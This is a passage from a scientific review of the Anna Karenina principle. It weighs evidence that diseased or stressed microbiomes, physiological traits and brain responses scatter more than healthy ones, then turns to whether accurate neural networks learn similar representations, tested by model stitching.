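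This reasoning assumes that the deviations cancel out, but they may not cancel when control is lost. In the example with one resident and three opportunists, the pool contains 40% of the resident and 20% of each opportunist. Its distance from a healthy community is 0.54, the same as each stressed host's, so a researcher would wrongly attribute the harm to a predictable shift even though each host is disturbed in its own way.

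Nobody appears to have published this comparison with diseased donors, although transplants from patients into animals are common. Ruszkowski, Kachlik and colleagues (2025), in *Fecal microbiota transplantation from patients into animals*, found 489 such studies and examined a random sample in detail. Of the 46 experiments that described whether they pooled stool, 27 didn't and 18 did. The remaining experiment pooled stool from control donors but not from lupus patients, so it didn't compare the two methods on the same disease.

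The closest experiment used healthy donors. *Reduction of product composition variability using pooled microbiome ecosystem therapy* (Reygner, Delannoy and colleagues, 2024) compared stool from single donors with pools from five to nine donors, which MaaT Pharma makes as a treatment. The pools were more alike than the single donations, with a median Bray–Curtis similarity (one minus the distance) of 0.63 against 0.39. Five days after infection with *Salmonella*, mice given pooled stool had lost about 4% of their weight, compared with 12% to 20% in the single-donor groups and about 19% in untreated mice. But the pools also contained more species than the single donations, which could account for the benefit. Pools from diseased donors would also contain more species, so a healthier outcome wouldn't by itself show that averaging had removed the harm.

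The mixture may also change once it is inside the mice. *Mouse adaptation of human inflammatory bowel diseases microbiota enhances colonization efficiency* reports that when mice received pooled stool from patients with inflammatory bowel disease, many of the microbes failed to establish themselves, and the mice ended up with quite different communities and degrees of colitis. The experiment would also need many separate pools, each from different patients, because giving twenty mice the same mixture tests only one mixture. *Geographic differences in gut microbiota composition impact susceptibility to enteric infection* warns against treating mice that share a donor or a pool as independent samples.

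## What studies of stressed and diseased hosts have found

Tests of the principle in microbiomes have found that variation among hosts rises with disease or stress more often than it falls. But falls are also common, and the same disease can show a rise in one data set and a fall in another.

### Diabetes, obesity and inflamed bowels

In 2011, Giongo and colleagues described the gut microbes of a few young children at high genetic risk of type 1 diabetes. Children who stayed healthy developed more stable microbiomes as they approached the toddler stage, while those who later developed the autoimmunity that often leads to diabetes had less diverse and less stable ones. Stability over time differs from similarity between children, though a loss of control over the microbiome could reduce both.

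Holmes, Harris and Quince (2012), in *Dirichlet Multinomial Mixtures*, applied the Anna Karenina principle to obesity. They reanalysed 278 stool samples from 154 people (twins and their mothers). Their statistical model treats each microbial community as a random draw from one of several clusters. Each cluster has an average composition and a precision, θ, with higher values meaning that draws lie closer to the average. One cluster was enough to describe the samples from lean people, but those from obese people required three. The obese clusters differed from one another, but their combined average was close to the lean one. Holmes and colleagues proposed that obesity makes a disturbed microbiome more likely, rather than having a distinct microbiome of its own.

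The evidence for this was weak. Modelling lean and obese people separately didn't fit the data significantly better than ignoring body weight. There were also only 61 samples from lean people, compared with 193 from obese people. Because the method adds a cluster only when the data support it, a small group can look more uniform than it is.

Holmes and colleagues found a clearer difference in a second data set, on inflammatory bowel disease. θ was 22.2 for 35 healthy people and 5.1 for 15 people with Crohn's disease of the ileum, the last part of the small intestine. For a microbe with the same average share in both groups, these values imply about 3.8 times as much variance among the patients. But θ was 39.4 for 12 people with Crohn's disease of the colon and 38.5 for 16 people with ulcerative colitis, which implies about 40% less variance than among healthy people. Pooling all the Crohn's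 patients would have mixed a group that varied more than healthy people with one that varied less.

The ileal patients' microbiomes had also shifted in a common direction, so a disease can both shift microbiomes and make them vary more from patient to patient. *Faecalibacterium*, for example, fell from about 4.4% of the average community to 1.5%, while *Escherichia* and its close relative *Shigella* rose from 0.6% to 3.9%.

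### Corals, smokers and chimpanzees

When Zaneveld and colleagues set out their hypothesis in 2017, they drew on cases from very different hosts. In one case, a three-year field experiment, simulated overfishing and nutrient pollution destabilised the microbiomes of corals. Unlike surveys of patients, the experiment could rule out the possibility that unstable microbiomes had led to greater exposure to stress, because the researchers imposed the stress themselves.

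Smokers' airways also had greater variation. Because smoking is an exposure rather than a disease, this suggests that variation can rise before anyone falls ill, but it doesn't show that the variation contributes to later illness.

The gut microbiomes of wild chimpanzees with SIV, the HIV-like virus, destabilised about five months before death. This timing fits the idea that a failing immune system loses control of the gut's microbes, although immune failure could also have caused both the instability and the deaths. Because the instability appeared late, a survey of mostly recently infected animals could miss it.

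### A test across 27 data sets

Individual cases can't show how common the effect is, because researchers may pick the ones that fit. Ma (2020) applied one method to 27 existing data sets in *Testing the Anna Karenina Principle in Human Microbiome-Associated Diseases*. The data sets covered conditions from gout to schizophrenia and microbiomes from the gut, mouth, nose, skin, lungs, vagina, semen and breast milk.

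Ma measured variation with Hill numbers, which express diversity as an effective number of species. If species *i* makes up a share *p*ᵢ of a community, its diversity is

*D* = (Σ *p*ᵢ^*q*)^(1/(1 − *q*)),

where *q*, the order, sets how much abundance matters. (At *q* = 1 the formula needs a limit.) At *q* = 0, *D* is simply the number of species, and at higher orders the dominant species count for more. To compare two hosts, Ma pooled their communities and divided the diversity of the pool by the average diversity of the two hosts. The result is 1 if the communities are identical and 2 if they have nothing in common.

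Suppose two of the imaginary scattered hosts from earlier are pooled. Each is 90% one species, a different one in each host, and 5% each of the other two. At *q* = 2, each host has an effective 1.2 species and the pool has 2.2, so the ratio of pool to host is about 1.8. At *q* = 0, each host and the pool have three species, so the ratio is 1. The scatter disappears because the hosts differ only in the abundance of each species, which *q* = 0 ignores.

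Ma calculated this ratio for every pair of patients and every pair of healthy people in a data set. A Wilcoxon test, which checks whether the values in one group tend to be higher than those in another, then determined whether the patients varied more. The results were as follows, as percentages of about 40 comparisons, since some data sets supplied more than one:

| Order *q* | Anna Karenina effect | Reverse | No difference |
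|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (all species count equally) | 38% | 33% | 29% |
| 1 | 50% | 33% | 26% |
| 2 | 50% | 29% | 24% |
| 3 (dominant species count most) | 57% | 26% | 24% |

Ma reports the effect in about half of cases, the reverse in a quarter and neither in a quarter, and regards this as strong support for the hypothesis. Ma also concludes that the effect mainly involves the most abundant species, because it became more common at higher orders.

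Three of the rows add up to more than 100%. So do the results of a second analysis, in which Ma used a measure of similarity and reported 20 effects, 12 reversals and 11 cases of no difference among 40 comparisons. This happened because Ma used one-sided tests for effects and reversals but a two-sided test for cases of no difference. Three of the 40 comparisons passed a one-sided test but failed the two-sided one, so Ma counted them twice. Using the two-sided test throughout leaves 18 effects, 11 reversals and 11 cases of no difference.

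An 18 to 11 split isn't very lopsided. If each of the 29 comparisons were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would happen about a quarter of the time. Some comparisons also overlap, since four of the 18 effects come from one study of semen, which Ma analysed by genus and again by species. One of the 11 reversals compares a healthy group with neurotypical children from an autism study, so neither group had autism.

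The Wilcoxon test also assumes that values are independent, but the distances between pairs of hosts aren't. One unusual patient in a group of 50 produces 49 large distances. The number of pairs also grows much faster than the number of hosts, so even a trivial difference can look statistically significant. The 196 samples from obese people in the obesity data make 19,110 pairs. Ma repeated the analysis with Cohen's *d*, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread within the groups, and got much the same totals. But most of the differences were small. Only 10 of 42 comparisons of similarity reached a *d* of 0.5, which is conventionally considered a medium-sized difference. Six of those were in the direction of the Anna Karenina effect and four were in the opposite direction.

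Ma's figures also show that healthy people's microbiomes differed widely and were only slightly more alike than patients' microbiomes. The similarity measure compares each species' share of two people's microbiomes, then divides the sum of the smaller shares by the sum of the larger ones. It averaged 0.138 among healthy people and 0.118 among patients, which means that two healthy people typically had about 24% of their communities in common and two patients about 21%.

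Ma's data sets included the smokers that Zaneveld and colleagues had cited, and Ma confirmed that their microbial communities varied more than those of non-smokers. Average similarity was 0.29 among smokers and 0.42 among non-smokers in the oral samples, and 0.160 and 0.175 in the nostrils. The oral difference was largest when all species counted equally and smallest when the dominant ones counted most. This agrees with the original study, where the difference was clear only when measured by which species were present, but it is the opposite of Ma's overall pattern. A separate comparison of six smokers with nine non-smokers found no difference.

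Ma also reanalysed the twin data that Holmes and colleagues had used, and the result depended on the measure. Obese people varied slightly less than lean people at *q* = 0 and slightly more at *q* = 3, and they were more alike on the similarity measure.

Anyone using these results has to check whether higher or lower similarity was counted as an Anna Karenina effect. Ma correctly counts lower similarity among patients as the effect in the table captions, but says the opposite when describing the method. Hoang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Dysbiotic microbiome variation in colorectal cancer patients is linked to lifestyles*, applied the measure to 331 cancer patients and counted higher similarity as the effect. They reported an effect for smoking, drinking and diabetes, and the reverse for obesity and high blood pressure. If their index measures similarity, these labels are reversed. But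 its values are around 0.8, far above any in Ma's tables, so it may actually measure dissimilarity, in which case the labels are right. Until it is clear which one the index measures, the study can't be used as evidence for or against the principle.

### Do gene functions scatter as well?

Different microbes can do the same job, so two patients could have very different species but similar sets of genes. Differences in species between patients might then matter little to the host. In *A Metagenomic Meta-analysis Reveals Functional Signatures of Health and Disease*, Armour, Nayfach and colleagues (2019) analysed gut samples from 1,473 people in eight studies of seven diseases. They grouped the microbes' genes into families by function, calculated Bray–Curtis distances from the amount of each family, and compared dispersion among patients with dispersion among controls.

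Gene functions were more dispersed in colorectal cancer, Crohn's disease and liver cirrhosis, less dispersed in obesity, and not detectably different in ulcerative colitis, type 2 diabetes or rheumatoid arthritis. The proportion of conditions with higher dispersion was about the same as Ma's analysis found for species. The obesity result is less certain than the others because Armour and colleagues had to combine studies from different countries. The study a sample came from accounted for 18.1% of the variation in gene functions, while obesity accounted for only 1.2%. If the controls came from a more varied mix of studies than the obese people did, that alone could have made the obese group look more uniform.

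Several conditions appear in more than one of these analyses:

| Condition | Holmes and colleagues (genera) | Ma (similarity of species) | Armour and colleagues (gene functions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crohn's disease | More variation in the ileal form, less in the colonic form | No difference in one data set, more variation in another | More variation |
| Ulcerative colitis | Less variation | More in one data set, less in another | No difference |
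| Obesity | More clusters, but no better fit | Less variation | Less variation |
| Colorectal cancer | Not studied | More variation | More variation |

Only colorectal cancer shows a rise wherever researchers looked for one. Ulcerative colitis shows every possible result.

These studies test whether people with the same disease differ from one another. Tolstoy's line could also mean that each disease disturbs the microbiome in its own way. Armour and colleagues found groups of genes that distinguished patients from controls, and 78% of these groups did so in two or more diseases. The difference was not always in the same direction. Genes for transporting cobalt and nickel were scarcer than normal in colorectal cancer and Crohn's disease but more plentiful in cirrhosis and type 2 diabetes.

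*Gene-level metagenomic architectures across diseases yield high-resolution microbiome diagnostic indicators* also compared seven diseases. It reports that the species and metabolic pathways of unhealthy microbiomes generally differed between diseases, but that their individual genes partly overlapped. Of 6,344 species, pathways and genes linked to more than one condition, only about one in eight were linked to different conditions in opposite directions. Different diseases therefore have a good deal in common, at least among the features they share.

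### Less variation during flare-ups

The cystic fibrosis study mentioned earlier reached the opposite conclusion to Zaneveld and colleagues, a disagreement made explicit in the paper. People with cystic fibrosis have long-lasting lung infections, with occasional flare-ups that need intravenous antibiotics. *Microbiome networks and change-point analysis reveal key community changes* used 266 sputum samples from 18 patients, collected when they were stable, when they were unwell and during flare-ups.

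The researchers used principal coordinates analysis, which places samples in a space whose axes each capture a share of the variation, starting with the largest. During flare-ups, 6% of the axes captured half the variation among the most interconnected microbes, compared with more than 36% in the other two states. They interpreted this as a sign that the community was more rigidly structured during flare-ups. They suspected that bacteria that grow without oxygen were the specific microbial cause, because these made up most of the highly connected microbes during flare-ups. Mucus can block parts of the lung and cut off their oxygen, which would favour the same kinds of bacteria in different patients.

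However, the number of axes doesn't measure dispersion. Samples that lie along a single line need only one axis, no matter how far apart they are. The percentages in the paper also imply that only about 16 samples came from flare-ups and about 80 from stable periods, and fewer samples mean fewer axes. Ma's analysis offers a little independent support. In another group of cystic fibrosis patients, samples from flare-ups were slightly more alike than samples taken at the end of treatment, with average similarities of 0.201 and 0.196, but the antibiotics used in treatment could explain such a small difference.

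### Results from 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have published a broader test than Ma's since 2020, but individual studies continue. *A short-term sublethal oral exposure to microcystin-LR disrupts cecal microbiome homeostasis* (2025) describes one of the few randomised experiments. For a week, eight young female mallards received a daily dose of microcystin-LR, a toxin made by blue-green algae, and eight others received empty capsules. The researchers then sequenced RNA from the caeca, the pouches where a duck's microbes ferment plant fibre, to see which microbes were active and what they were doing.

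The toxin didn't shift the average on any measure, but it made the birds less alike on some. The number of active strains, relative to its average, varied about 2.5 times as much among exposed birds as among unexposed birds. Dispersion also rose for active antibiotic-resistance genes (*p* = 0.035), protein families (*p* = 0.033) and enzymes (*p* = 0.049), but the rise for the strains themselves could easily have been chance (*p* = 0.315). The researchers ran eight tests of dispersion, and none of the results would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. The experiment tentatively supports the principle, and random assignment rules out many of the usual confounders, but it needs repeating with more birds.

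Studies of heat stress have supported the principle less than biologists expected. *Aiptasia* is a small sea anemone that biologists study in place of corals because it also depends on algae living in its tissues. In *Symbiont Identity Impacts Prokaryotic Microbiome Dynamics During Heat Stress*, Glynn, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) gave genetically identical anemones one of two strains of algae, raised the water from 27°C to 34°C and took samples over 96 hours. They predicted that bacterial communities would become more variable during the heating, particularly in anemones with the more heat-sensitive algae, but found no strong evidence of this. Communities in those anemones differed more from one another on one of four network measures, but they did so throughout the experiment.

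That could mean that vulnerable animals have variable microbiomes even without stress, rather than developing them in response to it. The experiment can't settle this, because Glynn and colleagues ran the heated and unheated anemones at different times and the laboratory processed their DNA differently. They also combined three anemones in each sample, which averages out some of the variation between individuals. Earlier studies of corals and *Aiptasia* had reported the expected rise in variability, including one that kept anemones warm for much longer.

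Two recent studies of people found little effect. O'Reilly, Giesbrecht and colleagues (2026), in *Not all stress is equal*, sampled 39 healthy students once around their exams and once at a quieter time, about 39 days apart on average. Around exams, the students were more anxious and slept worse, and their cortisol, a stress hormone, rose more sharply after waking. The diversity and overall composition of their gut microbes did not differ between the two periods. Dispersion could still have changed while the average composition stayed the same, as it did in the scattered hosts, but there was no sign of a broad disturbance.

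Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Gut microbiota profiles in anorexia nervosa*, tested dispersion in 30 women with anorexia and 30 healthy women, none of whom had recently taken antibiotics. The groups' averages differed slightly, with diagnosis accounting for 2% to 3% of the variation, but their dispersions didn't differ significantly (*p* = 0.505 on one distance measure and 0.238 on another). Both measures record only which microbes are present, so neither would detect it if anorexia made different microbes dominant in different patients without removing any.

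The 2026 review *Translational microbiomes in agriculture* describes greater microbiome dispersion as a common sign of stress or disease in crops. Its examples include soil after heat shock, soil around the roots of tomato plants with bacterial wilt, and pepper plants with a fungal wilt. But it also reports that soybean and rice plants with parasitic worms (nematodes) in their roots have more uniform microbiomes than healthy plants.

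### What separates the cases

Zaneveld and colleagues distinguished disturbances that weaken control over the microbiome from those that favour particular microbes, and some of the cases fit this distinction. Low oxygen in the lungs of people with cystic fibrosis could favour particular microbes, and a nematode might do the same by altering every root it infects in a similar way. Weakened control fits the corals and the dying chimpanzees better. Ileal Crohn's disease seems to combine the two, since patients' communities became less alike but also shifted in a common direction.

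The length and severity of the stress may also matter. The corals were stressed for three years and the chimpanzees were close to death, while the students had a few weeks of exams and the anemones had four days of heat. The mallards only partly fit this pattern, because a week of a non-lethal dose produced some scatter. Severe stress could also reduce scatter, as in the earlier model where all hosts end up in the same diseased state. None of these studies compared enough levels of stress to test either possibility.

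Some of the disagreement comes from how the studies measured variation. In the obesity data, the direction of the difference depended on how much weight the measure gave the dominant species. In the mallards, the scatter was clearer in several functions than in the species. A researcher who tries several measures and reports the one that shows a rise in variation will find more Anna Karenina effects than one who chooses a single measure beforehand.

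Most of these explanations came after the results, so a better test is whether the hypothesis correctly predicts results in advance. Zaneveld and colleagues expected less variation in some conditions, including chronic gum disease. In one of Ma's data sets, samples from people with gum disease were more alike than healthy samples on the similarity measure, although one of the two comparisons reversed when dominant species were given more weight.

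HIV damages the immune system, so it should be a favourable case for finding more variation between patients' microbiomes. Ma analysed three gut data sets. Untreated patients varied more than uninfected people in two of them and less in the third. Treated patients also varied more in two and less in one, but the exception was a different data set. There was no significant difference in the lungs. Some groups were very small, with as few as seven untreated patients, so chance may explain part of the inconsistency. For now, knowing that a disease weakens the immune system isn't enough to predict whether patients' microbiomes will vary more.

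## The principle in physiology and in human brain responses

Stressed individuals may spread out in many directions or along a single line, and a rise in dispersion alone does not show which. The correlations between their traits help to distinguish the two. Two traits are correlated if individuals who are high on one tend to be high, or tend to be low, on the other. Gorban, Smirnova and Tyukina (2009) reviewed measurements of people, mice and plants in *Correlations, Risk and Crisis* and concluded that stress typically raises both the variance of traits and the correlations between them, often before obvious symptoms appear.

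### Why variance and correlation can rise together

One of their data sets comes from people who had moved to the Far North of Russia. While adjusting to the move, 54 of them fell ill and 98 didn't. After six months, the researchers measured the activity of six enzymes in their white blood cells and scaled each enzyme's activity to average 1. The variances of the six enzymes added up to 1.204 among the people who had been ill and 0.388 among the others.

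Gorban and colleagues summarise the correlations by adding up the sizes of those that are at least 0.5. Across the 15 pairs of the six enzymes, the total was 5.81 for the people who had been ill and 1.36 for the others. Each correlation counted is between 0.5 and 1 in size, so at least six pairs were this strongly correlated among the people who had been ill, and only two among the others. The illnesses came before these blood tests, so they may have caused the difference.

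Trees show a similar pattern. Ten Scots pines growing in the emissions of a coal-fired power station had needles with much the same average chemistry as ten pines outside the emissions, but 2.56 times the variance. The strong correlations between compounds also had a higher total, at 17.29 against 3.79. But ten trees are very few for estimating correlations. In a sample of that size, two unrelated compounds will show a correlation stronger than 0.5 by chance about one time in seven.

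It may seem odd that individuals can become less alike while their traits become more closely linked. Gorban and colleagues explain this with an idea from the stress researcher Hans Selye. Each individual has a limited resource *R* for coping with a harmful pressure *f*, and each unit of the resource cancels *a* units of pressure. The unmet pressure is ψ = *f* − *aR*, or zero if the individual has enough of the resource. Each trait *k* is then

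*x*ₖ = *μ*ₖ + *l*ₖψ + *ε*ₖ,

where *μ*ₖ is its normal value, *l*ₖ is how strongly unmet pressure changes it, and *ε*ₖ is ordinary variation between individuals.

Take four people who can cancel 2, 4, 6 and 8 units of pressure. Suppose that two of their traits each rise by one unit for every unit of unmet pressure, on top of ordinary variation with a variance of 1 that is unrelated between the two traits:

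| Pressure | Unmet pressure in the four people | Variance of each trait | Correlation between the traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 4, 2, 0, 0 | 3.75 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 8, 6, 4, 2 | 6 | 0.83 |

At a pressure of 6, two people have run out of the resource, and their unmet pressure raises both traits. This makes the four people less alike and makes the traits correlated. Once everyone has run out, extra pressure moves them all by the same amount, so it changes the averages but not the variance or the correlation. The weak point of the explanation is that Selye never managed to measure the resource.

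In this model, people under stress all move in the same direction, and they become less alike only because some move further than others. Zaneveld and colleagues described the same possibility for microbiomes. A rise in both variance and correlation is therefore evidence against a strong reading of the principle, in which people each fail in their own way.

If individuals failed in their own ways, variance would rise while correlations stayed weak. Gorban and colleagues report this combination in people and animals close to death. In one study, doctors monitored more than 100 patients for ten days after a heart attack. Average measurements didn't differ significantly between the patients who died and those who survived. But correlations grew steadily among the survivors and stayed low among those who died, apart from a brief rise on the seventh day. Few researchers have studied the stage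 close to death, and the model based on Selye's idea doesn't explain it. Healthy people also have weak correlations between traits, so only the higher variance distinguishes people near death from healthy ones.

Gorban and colleagues found the same joint rise in the share prices of 30 large British companies between 2006 and 2008. *Dynamic and Thermodynamic Models of Adaptation* (2021) reports that many studies since 1995 have found that correlations rise in financial crises. But companies also influence one another, so their prices can move together for reasons that don't apply to pine trees.

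### A model for pairs of people

Neuroscientists often use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) to scan people watching the same film. fMRI tracks changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity. To compare two viewers, researchers correlate the activity of the same brain region in each over the course of the film. This correlation measures how similar the two viewers' responses are, whereas the correlations in Gorban and colleagues' work measure how closely two traits are linked.

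Finn, Glerean and colleagues (2020), in *Idiosynchrony*, set out two models of how this likeness might depend on a trait such as memory or anxiety. In the nearest-neighbours model, two people's brain responses become more alike as their scores get closer. In the Anna Karenina model, likeness depends on how high the two scores are, which researchers can measure by their average or by the lower of the two. Suppose the scale runs from 1 to 9:

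| Scores of the pair | Nearest neighbours (difference) | Anna Karenina (average) | Anna Karenina (lower score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 9 | 0, most alike | 9, most alike | 9, most alike |
| 1 and 1 | 0, most alike | 1, least alike | 1, least alike |
| 1 and 9 | 8, least alike | 5, in between | 1, least alike |

The models' predictions differ most clearly for two people who both score 1. The nearest-neighbours model predicts that they are as alike as two people who both score 9, while the Anna Karenina model predicts that they have little in common.

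The averaging version also predicts that someone who scores 1 responds more like a person who scores 9 than like another person who scores 1. This follows if low scorers' responses scatter around one that high scorers share. Suppose all the high scorers respond identically, and each low scorer's response differs from theirs by one unit, in a direction at right angles to every other low scorer's. Each low scorer is then 1 unit from any high scorer but about 1.41 units from any other low scorer. If the low scorers all differed by one unit in the same direction, their responses would be identical, and the nearest-neighbours model would fit better. Comparing the two models can therefore test whether low scorers differ from high scorers in their own ways or in a shared way.

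### Memory, attention and noise

Finn and colleagues tested both models on 184 healthy adults from the Human Connectome Project, a large American brain-imaging study. The sample included many twins and siblings, so they split it into two groups of unrelated people. For each of 268 brain regions, they checked whether the similarity between pairs of people matched each model's predictions.

The Anna Karenina model fitted scores on a working-memory test in 52 regions in both groups, compared with two for the nearest-neighbours model. People with good working memory responded to the films alike, while people with poor working memory differed from them and from one another. Overall scores on personality traits such as extraversion predicted almost nothing under either model. But people who gave similar answers to the individual questions in the personality test had more similar responses in 16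 regions, which favours the nearest-neighbours model. *Personality similarity predicts synchronous neural responses in fMRI and EEG data* also found that people with similar personalities responded alike, in both fMRI and EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp.

The memory result replicated in new samples. Chamberlain, Corriveau and colleagues (2024), in *High performers demonstrate greater neural synchrony than low performers across behavioral domains*, studied 409 children and young people, most of them with a psychiatric or learning diagnosis, and 71 healthy adults. The Anna Karenina model fitted more brain regions than expected by chance for all six tests of memory, attention and reading, but not for questionnaires about social difficulties or about anxiety and depression. The young people watched a clip from the animated comedy *Despicable Me*, but the adults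 watched abstract moving images with no story, so high scorers' brain responses can't be alike only because they follow a plot in the same way.

Low scorers might also look different from everyone else because their scans contain more noise. Finn and colleagues write the activity of a region in person *i* at time *t* as

*x*ᵢ(*t*) = *c*(*t*) + *id*ᵢ(*t*) + *ε*ᵢ(*t*),

where *c* is the response everyone shares, *id*ᵢ is that person's own response to the film, and *ε*ᵢ is everything unrelated to the film, including daydreaming and noise from the scanner. A larger *id*ᵢ and a larger *ε*ᵢ both make a person less like everyone else, but only *id*ᵢ fits the idea of responding in one's own way. To separate them, researchers have to show each person the same film more than once. Finn and colleagues cite a study that did this with autistic people, whose responses varied more between individuals but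 stayed consistent when the same person watched again. They also cite a study in which the difference between autistic and non-autistic people came entirely from five participants. Chamberlain and colleagues adjusted for head movement, which removes one source of noise but not daydreaming.

### Loneliness and neuroticism

In *Lonely Individuals Process the World in Idiosyncratic Ways*, Baek, Hyon and colleagues (2023) predicted that people who aren't lonely would respond alike, while each lonely person would respond in their own way. They scanned 66 first-year students at the University of California, Los Angeles, as they watched 14 video clips, about an hour in total. The students also filled in a loneliness questionnaire.

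Brain responses were less alike in pairs of lonely students than in pairs of students who weren't lonely. The difference appeared in several regions that earlier studies had linked to interpreting stories and in parts of the brain's reward system. In many of these regions, it remained after Baek and colleagues controlled for how many friends each student had, whether the two students were friends, and their age, gender, ethnicity and home country. The study can't show whether unusual responses make people lonely or loneliness changes their responses.

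Baek and colleagues report that 35 students scored above the median for loneliness and 31 at or below it. This can't be exactly right, because no more than half of a group can score above its own median. But the finding doesn't depend on this split, because they got a similar pattern when they used the loneliness score of the lonelier person in each pair, which corresponds to the lower-score version of the Anna Karenina model.

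Later work on loneliness is only partly consistent with Baek and colleagues' findings. Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Loneliness as a modulator of intersubject neural alignment*, analysed 178 people from the Human Connectome Project and also found that lonely people's responses were mostly more individual. But during social scenes, lonely people were more alike in the nucleus accumbens, part of the reward system, whereas Baek and colleagues had found lonely students less alike in the left nucleus accumbens.

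Two other papers study loneliness without using films. *Loneliness corresponds with neural representations and language use* links loneliness to unusual brain activity when people think about celebrities. *Loneliness is associated with unstable and distorted emotion transition predictions* combines seven studies in which people judged how likely one emotion is to follow another. Lonely people's judgements were further from the group average. Distance from the average fits the Anna Karenina model, but it would also occur if lonely people shared the same unusual expectations.

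Neuroticism is a tendency towards anxiety, anger and low mood. *Trait-relevant movies amplify neuroticism-associated brain responses* (Popp, Weiß and colleagues, 2026) tested the principle for this trait in 174 people, again from the Human Connectome Project. People low in neuroticism had similar brain responses to the movies, while people high in it differed from one another. This pattern was stronger in scenes that other viewers had rated as more likely to provoke neurotic emotions.

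The effect was small. The correlation between the Anna Karenina model's predictions and the actual likeness of pairs averaged −0.08 across 200 brain regions. The minus sign means that low scorers were the ones who were alike. No single region remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The average was highly significant, but that test treats the regions as independent even though they all belong to the same people. The average in a second group was similar, at −0.095, but the two groups weren't fully independent either, because the researchers had formed them by separating relatives. Popp and colleagues also note that an earlier EEG study had found the nearest-neighbours pattern for neuroticism.

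The choice of film matters too. Leipold, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-subject correlations and their behavioral associations vary across movies*, analysed 318 people and 36 films. They tested whether people who were similar in personality, or in how they judged unfamiliar objects, had similar brain responses. The regions where this was true overlapped little from film to film. In the group of 112 people who judged objects, the brain maps for different films had an average correlation of 0.01. Leipold and colleagues didn't test the Anna Karenina model, but their results are a reason for caution about findings in particular regions, especially as three of the studies above used the same project's films and many of the same people.

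### Which end of the scale is alike?

The averaging version of the Anna Karenina model can detect similarity among people at either end of a scale. The correlation between the model and the brain data is positive if high scorers are alike and negative if low scorers are alike. Finn and colleagues regard this as an advantage, and it is useful for exploring data. But it makes the model harder to refute, because researchers can describe either result as an Anna Karenina effect.

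*A Neural Signature of the Bias Toward Self-Focus* leaves the researcher to specify whether people at the high or low end of a trait should be alike. That study predicted that people prone to anxiety and depression would be alike in how their brain activity changed at rest. Popp and colleagues found that people high in neuroticism, a closely related trait, differed from one another. They also tested a third model, in which people with middling scores are alike. Each of the three models can fit in reverse, so they could have reported any of six patterns. They preregistered a prediction that the choice of model would matter, but not which model would fit best. Baek and colleagues made a riskier prediction because they named the end that should be alike.

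A version closer to Tolstoy's would predict that people are always more alike at the better end of a scale. This fits the results for working memory and neuroticism, and most of the results for loneliness, but there are exceptions. *Sophisticated perspective-takers are distinctive* found that people who were better at working out what others think had more individual patterns of brain connectivity. Finn and several co-authors had earlier found that people more prone to paranoia responded more alike to an ambiguous story. This version also applies only to scales that have a better end, such as working memory or a neural network's accuracy, which excludes extraversion.

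## The Anna Karenina scenario for networks and the stitching experiments

Before asking whether accurate neural networks in general are alike, researchers asked whether two copies of the same network learn the same features when they are trained on the same data and differ only in their random initialization. A feature is a pattern in the input that a neuron responds to, such as a curve or a face. The two copies usually reach about the same accuracy, but they could do so by responding to quite different patterns.

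### Two random starts

In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four copies of an image classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies were almost equally accurate, at 58.65% to 58.84%. For each neuron in one copy, the researchers searched the same layer of another copy for the neuron whose responses to the photographs correlated most strongly with its own. In the earlier toy example, where network B had network A's neurons in a different order, every neuron would have a perfect match.

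Some of the real neurons came close to this, with correlations near 1, but for others the best partner had a correlation of only about 0.3. Li and colleagues concluded that the copies share a core of features, but each also learns some rare ones that the other lacks. The matches were best in the first layer and worst in the fourth.

Looking for a single match for each neuron can miss similarity, though. Suppose one network has one neuron for how furry an animal is and one for how large it is, while a second network has one neuron for the sum of the two and one for the difference. Both networks hold the same information, but if fur and size are unrelated and vary equally, no neuron in the second network correlates with one in the first at more than about 0.71.

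Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, avoided this problem by comparing groups of neurons. Two groups match if each neuron's responses are a weighted sum of the responses in the other group, to within a chosen error. This is a natural standard because the next layer also works with weighted sums. To find the largest match, a program starts with all the neurons in both layers, removes any that the other network's remaining neurons can't reproduce, and repeats this until none need removing. The similarity score is the share of neurons left at the end.

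The two networks in the fur example would get a perfect score, but real networks scored very low in most of their convolutional layers, which apply the same small pattern detectors at every position in an image. The score was almost zero in deep networks. Layers near the input or output sometimes scored higher, but Wang and colleagues attributed this to the networks starting from the same images and having to reach the same correct answers.

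One method found a good deal in common between the networks, while a more flexible method found very little. The more flexible method may have found less partly because it is stricter in another way. Removing one neuron can make another impossible to reproduce, and then that one must be removed too. The score also counts every neuron equally, whether or not it affects the network's answers. Two networks, like two livestock species, could share everything their success depends on and still differ in many other ways. Wang and colleagues ended by asking whether the networks were really so different or the measure was the wrong one.

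### Two scenarios and two predictions

Bansal and colleagues compared two extreme possibilities. In the "snowflakes" scenario, every well-performing network works in its own way. Two networks can have incompatible internal representations even if they differ only in their random initialization, and changing the data, architecture or training method makes them less compatible still. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, all successful networks learn roughly the same representations. Every good vision network would contain curve detectors, for example, and a better network would have better curve detectors.

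The snowflakes scenario is plausible. A large network has far more weights than it needs to fit its training images, so an enormous number of settings fit them perfectly. Some of these settings amount to memorising the images. Training could therefore fit the images perfectly without arriving at similar settings each time.

Bansal and colleagues drew two predictions from the Anna Karenina scenario. The first, "all roads lead to Rome", is that if successful networks have similar internals, putting part of one into another should lose little accuracy. The second, "more is better", is that if a stronger network has a better version of the same representations, putting part of it into a weaker network should make the weaker one more accurate.

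### How model stitching works

To test the predictions, Bansal and colleagues used model stitching, which Lenc and Vedaldi had introduced in 2015. It joins the early layers of one trained network to the late layers of another:

1. Train two networks, *A* and *B*, and then freeze them, so that none of their weights can change.
2. Cut both networks at the same layer. Keep the early layers of *B* and the late layers of *A*.
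3. Put a small new layer, the stitching layer, between the two parts.
4. Train only the stitching layer, using the task's training images.
5. Measure the error of the joined network on test images and compare it with the error of *A* on its own.

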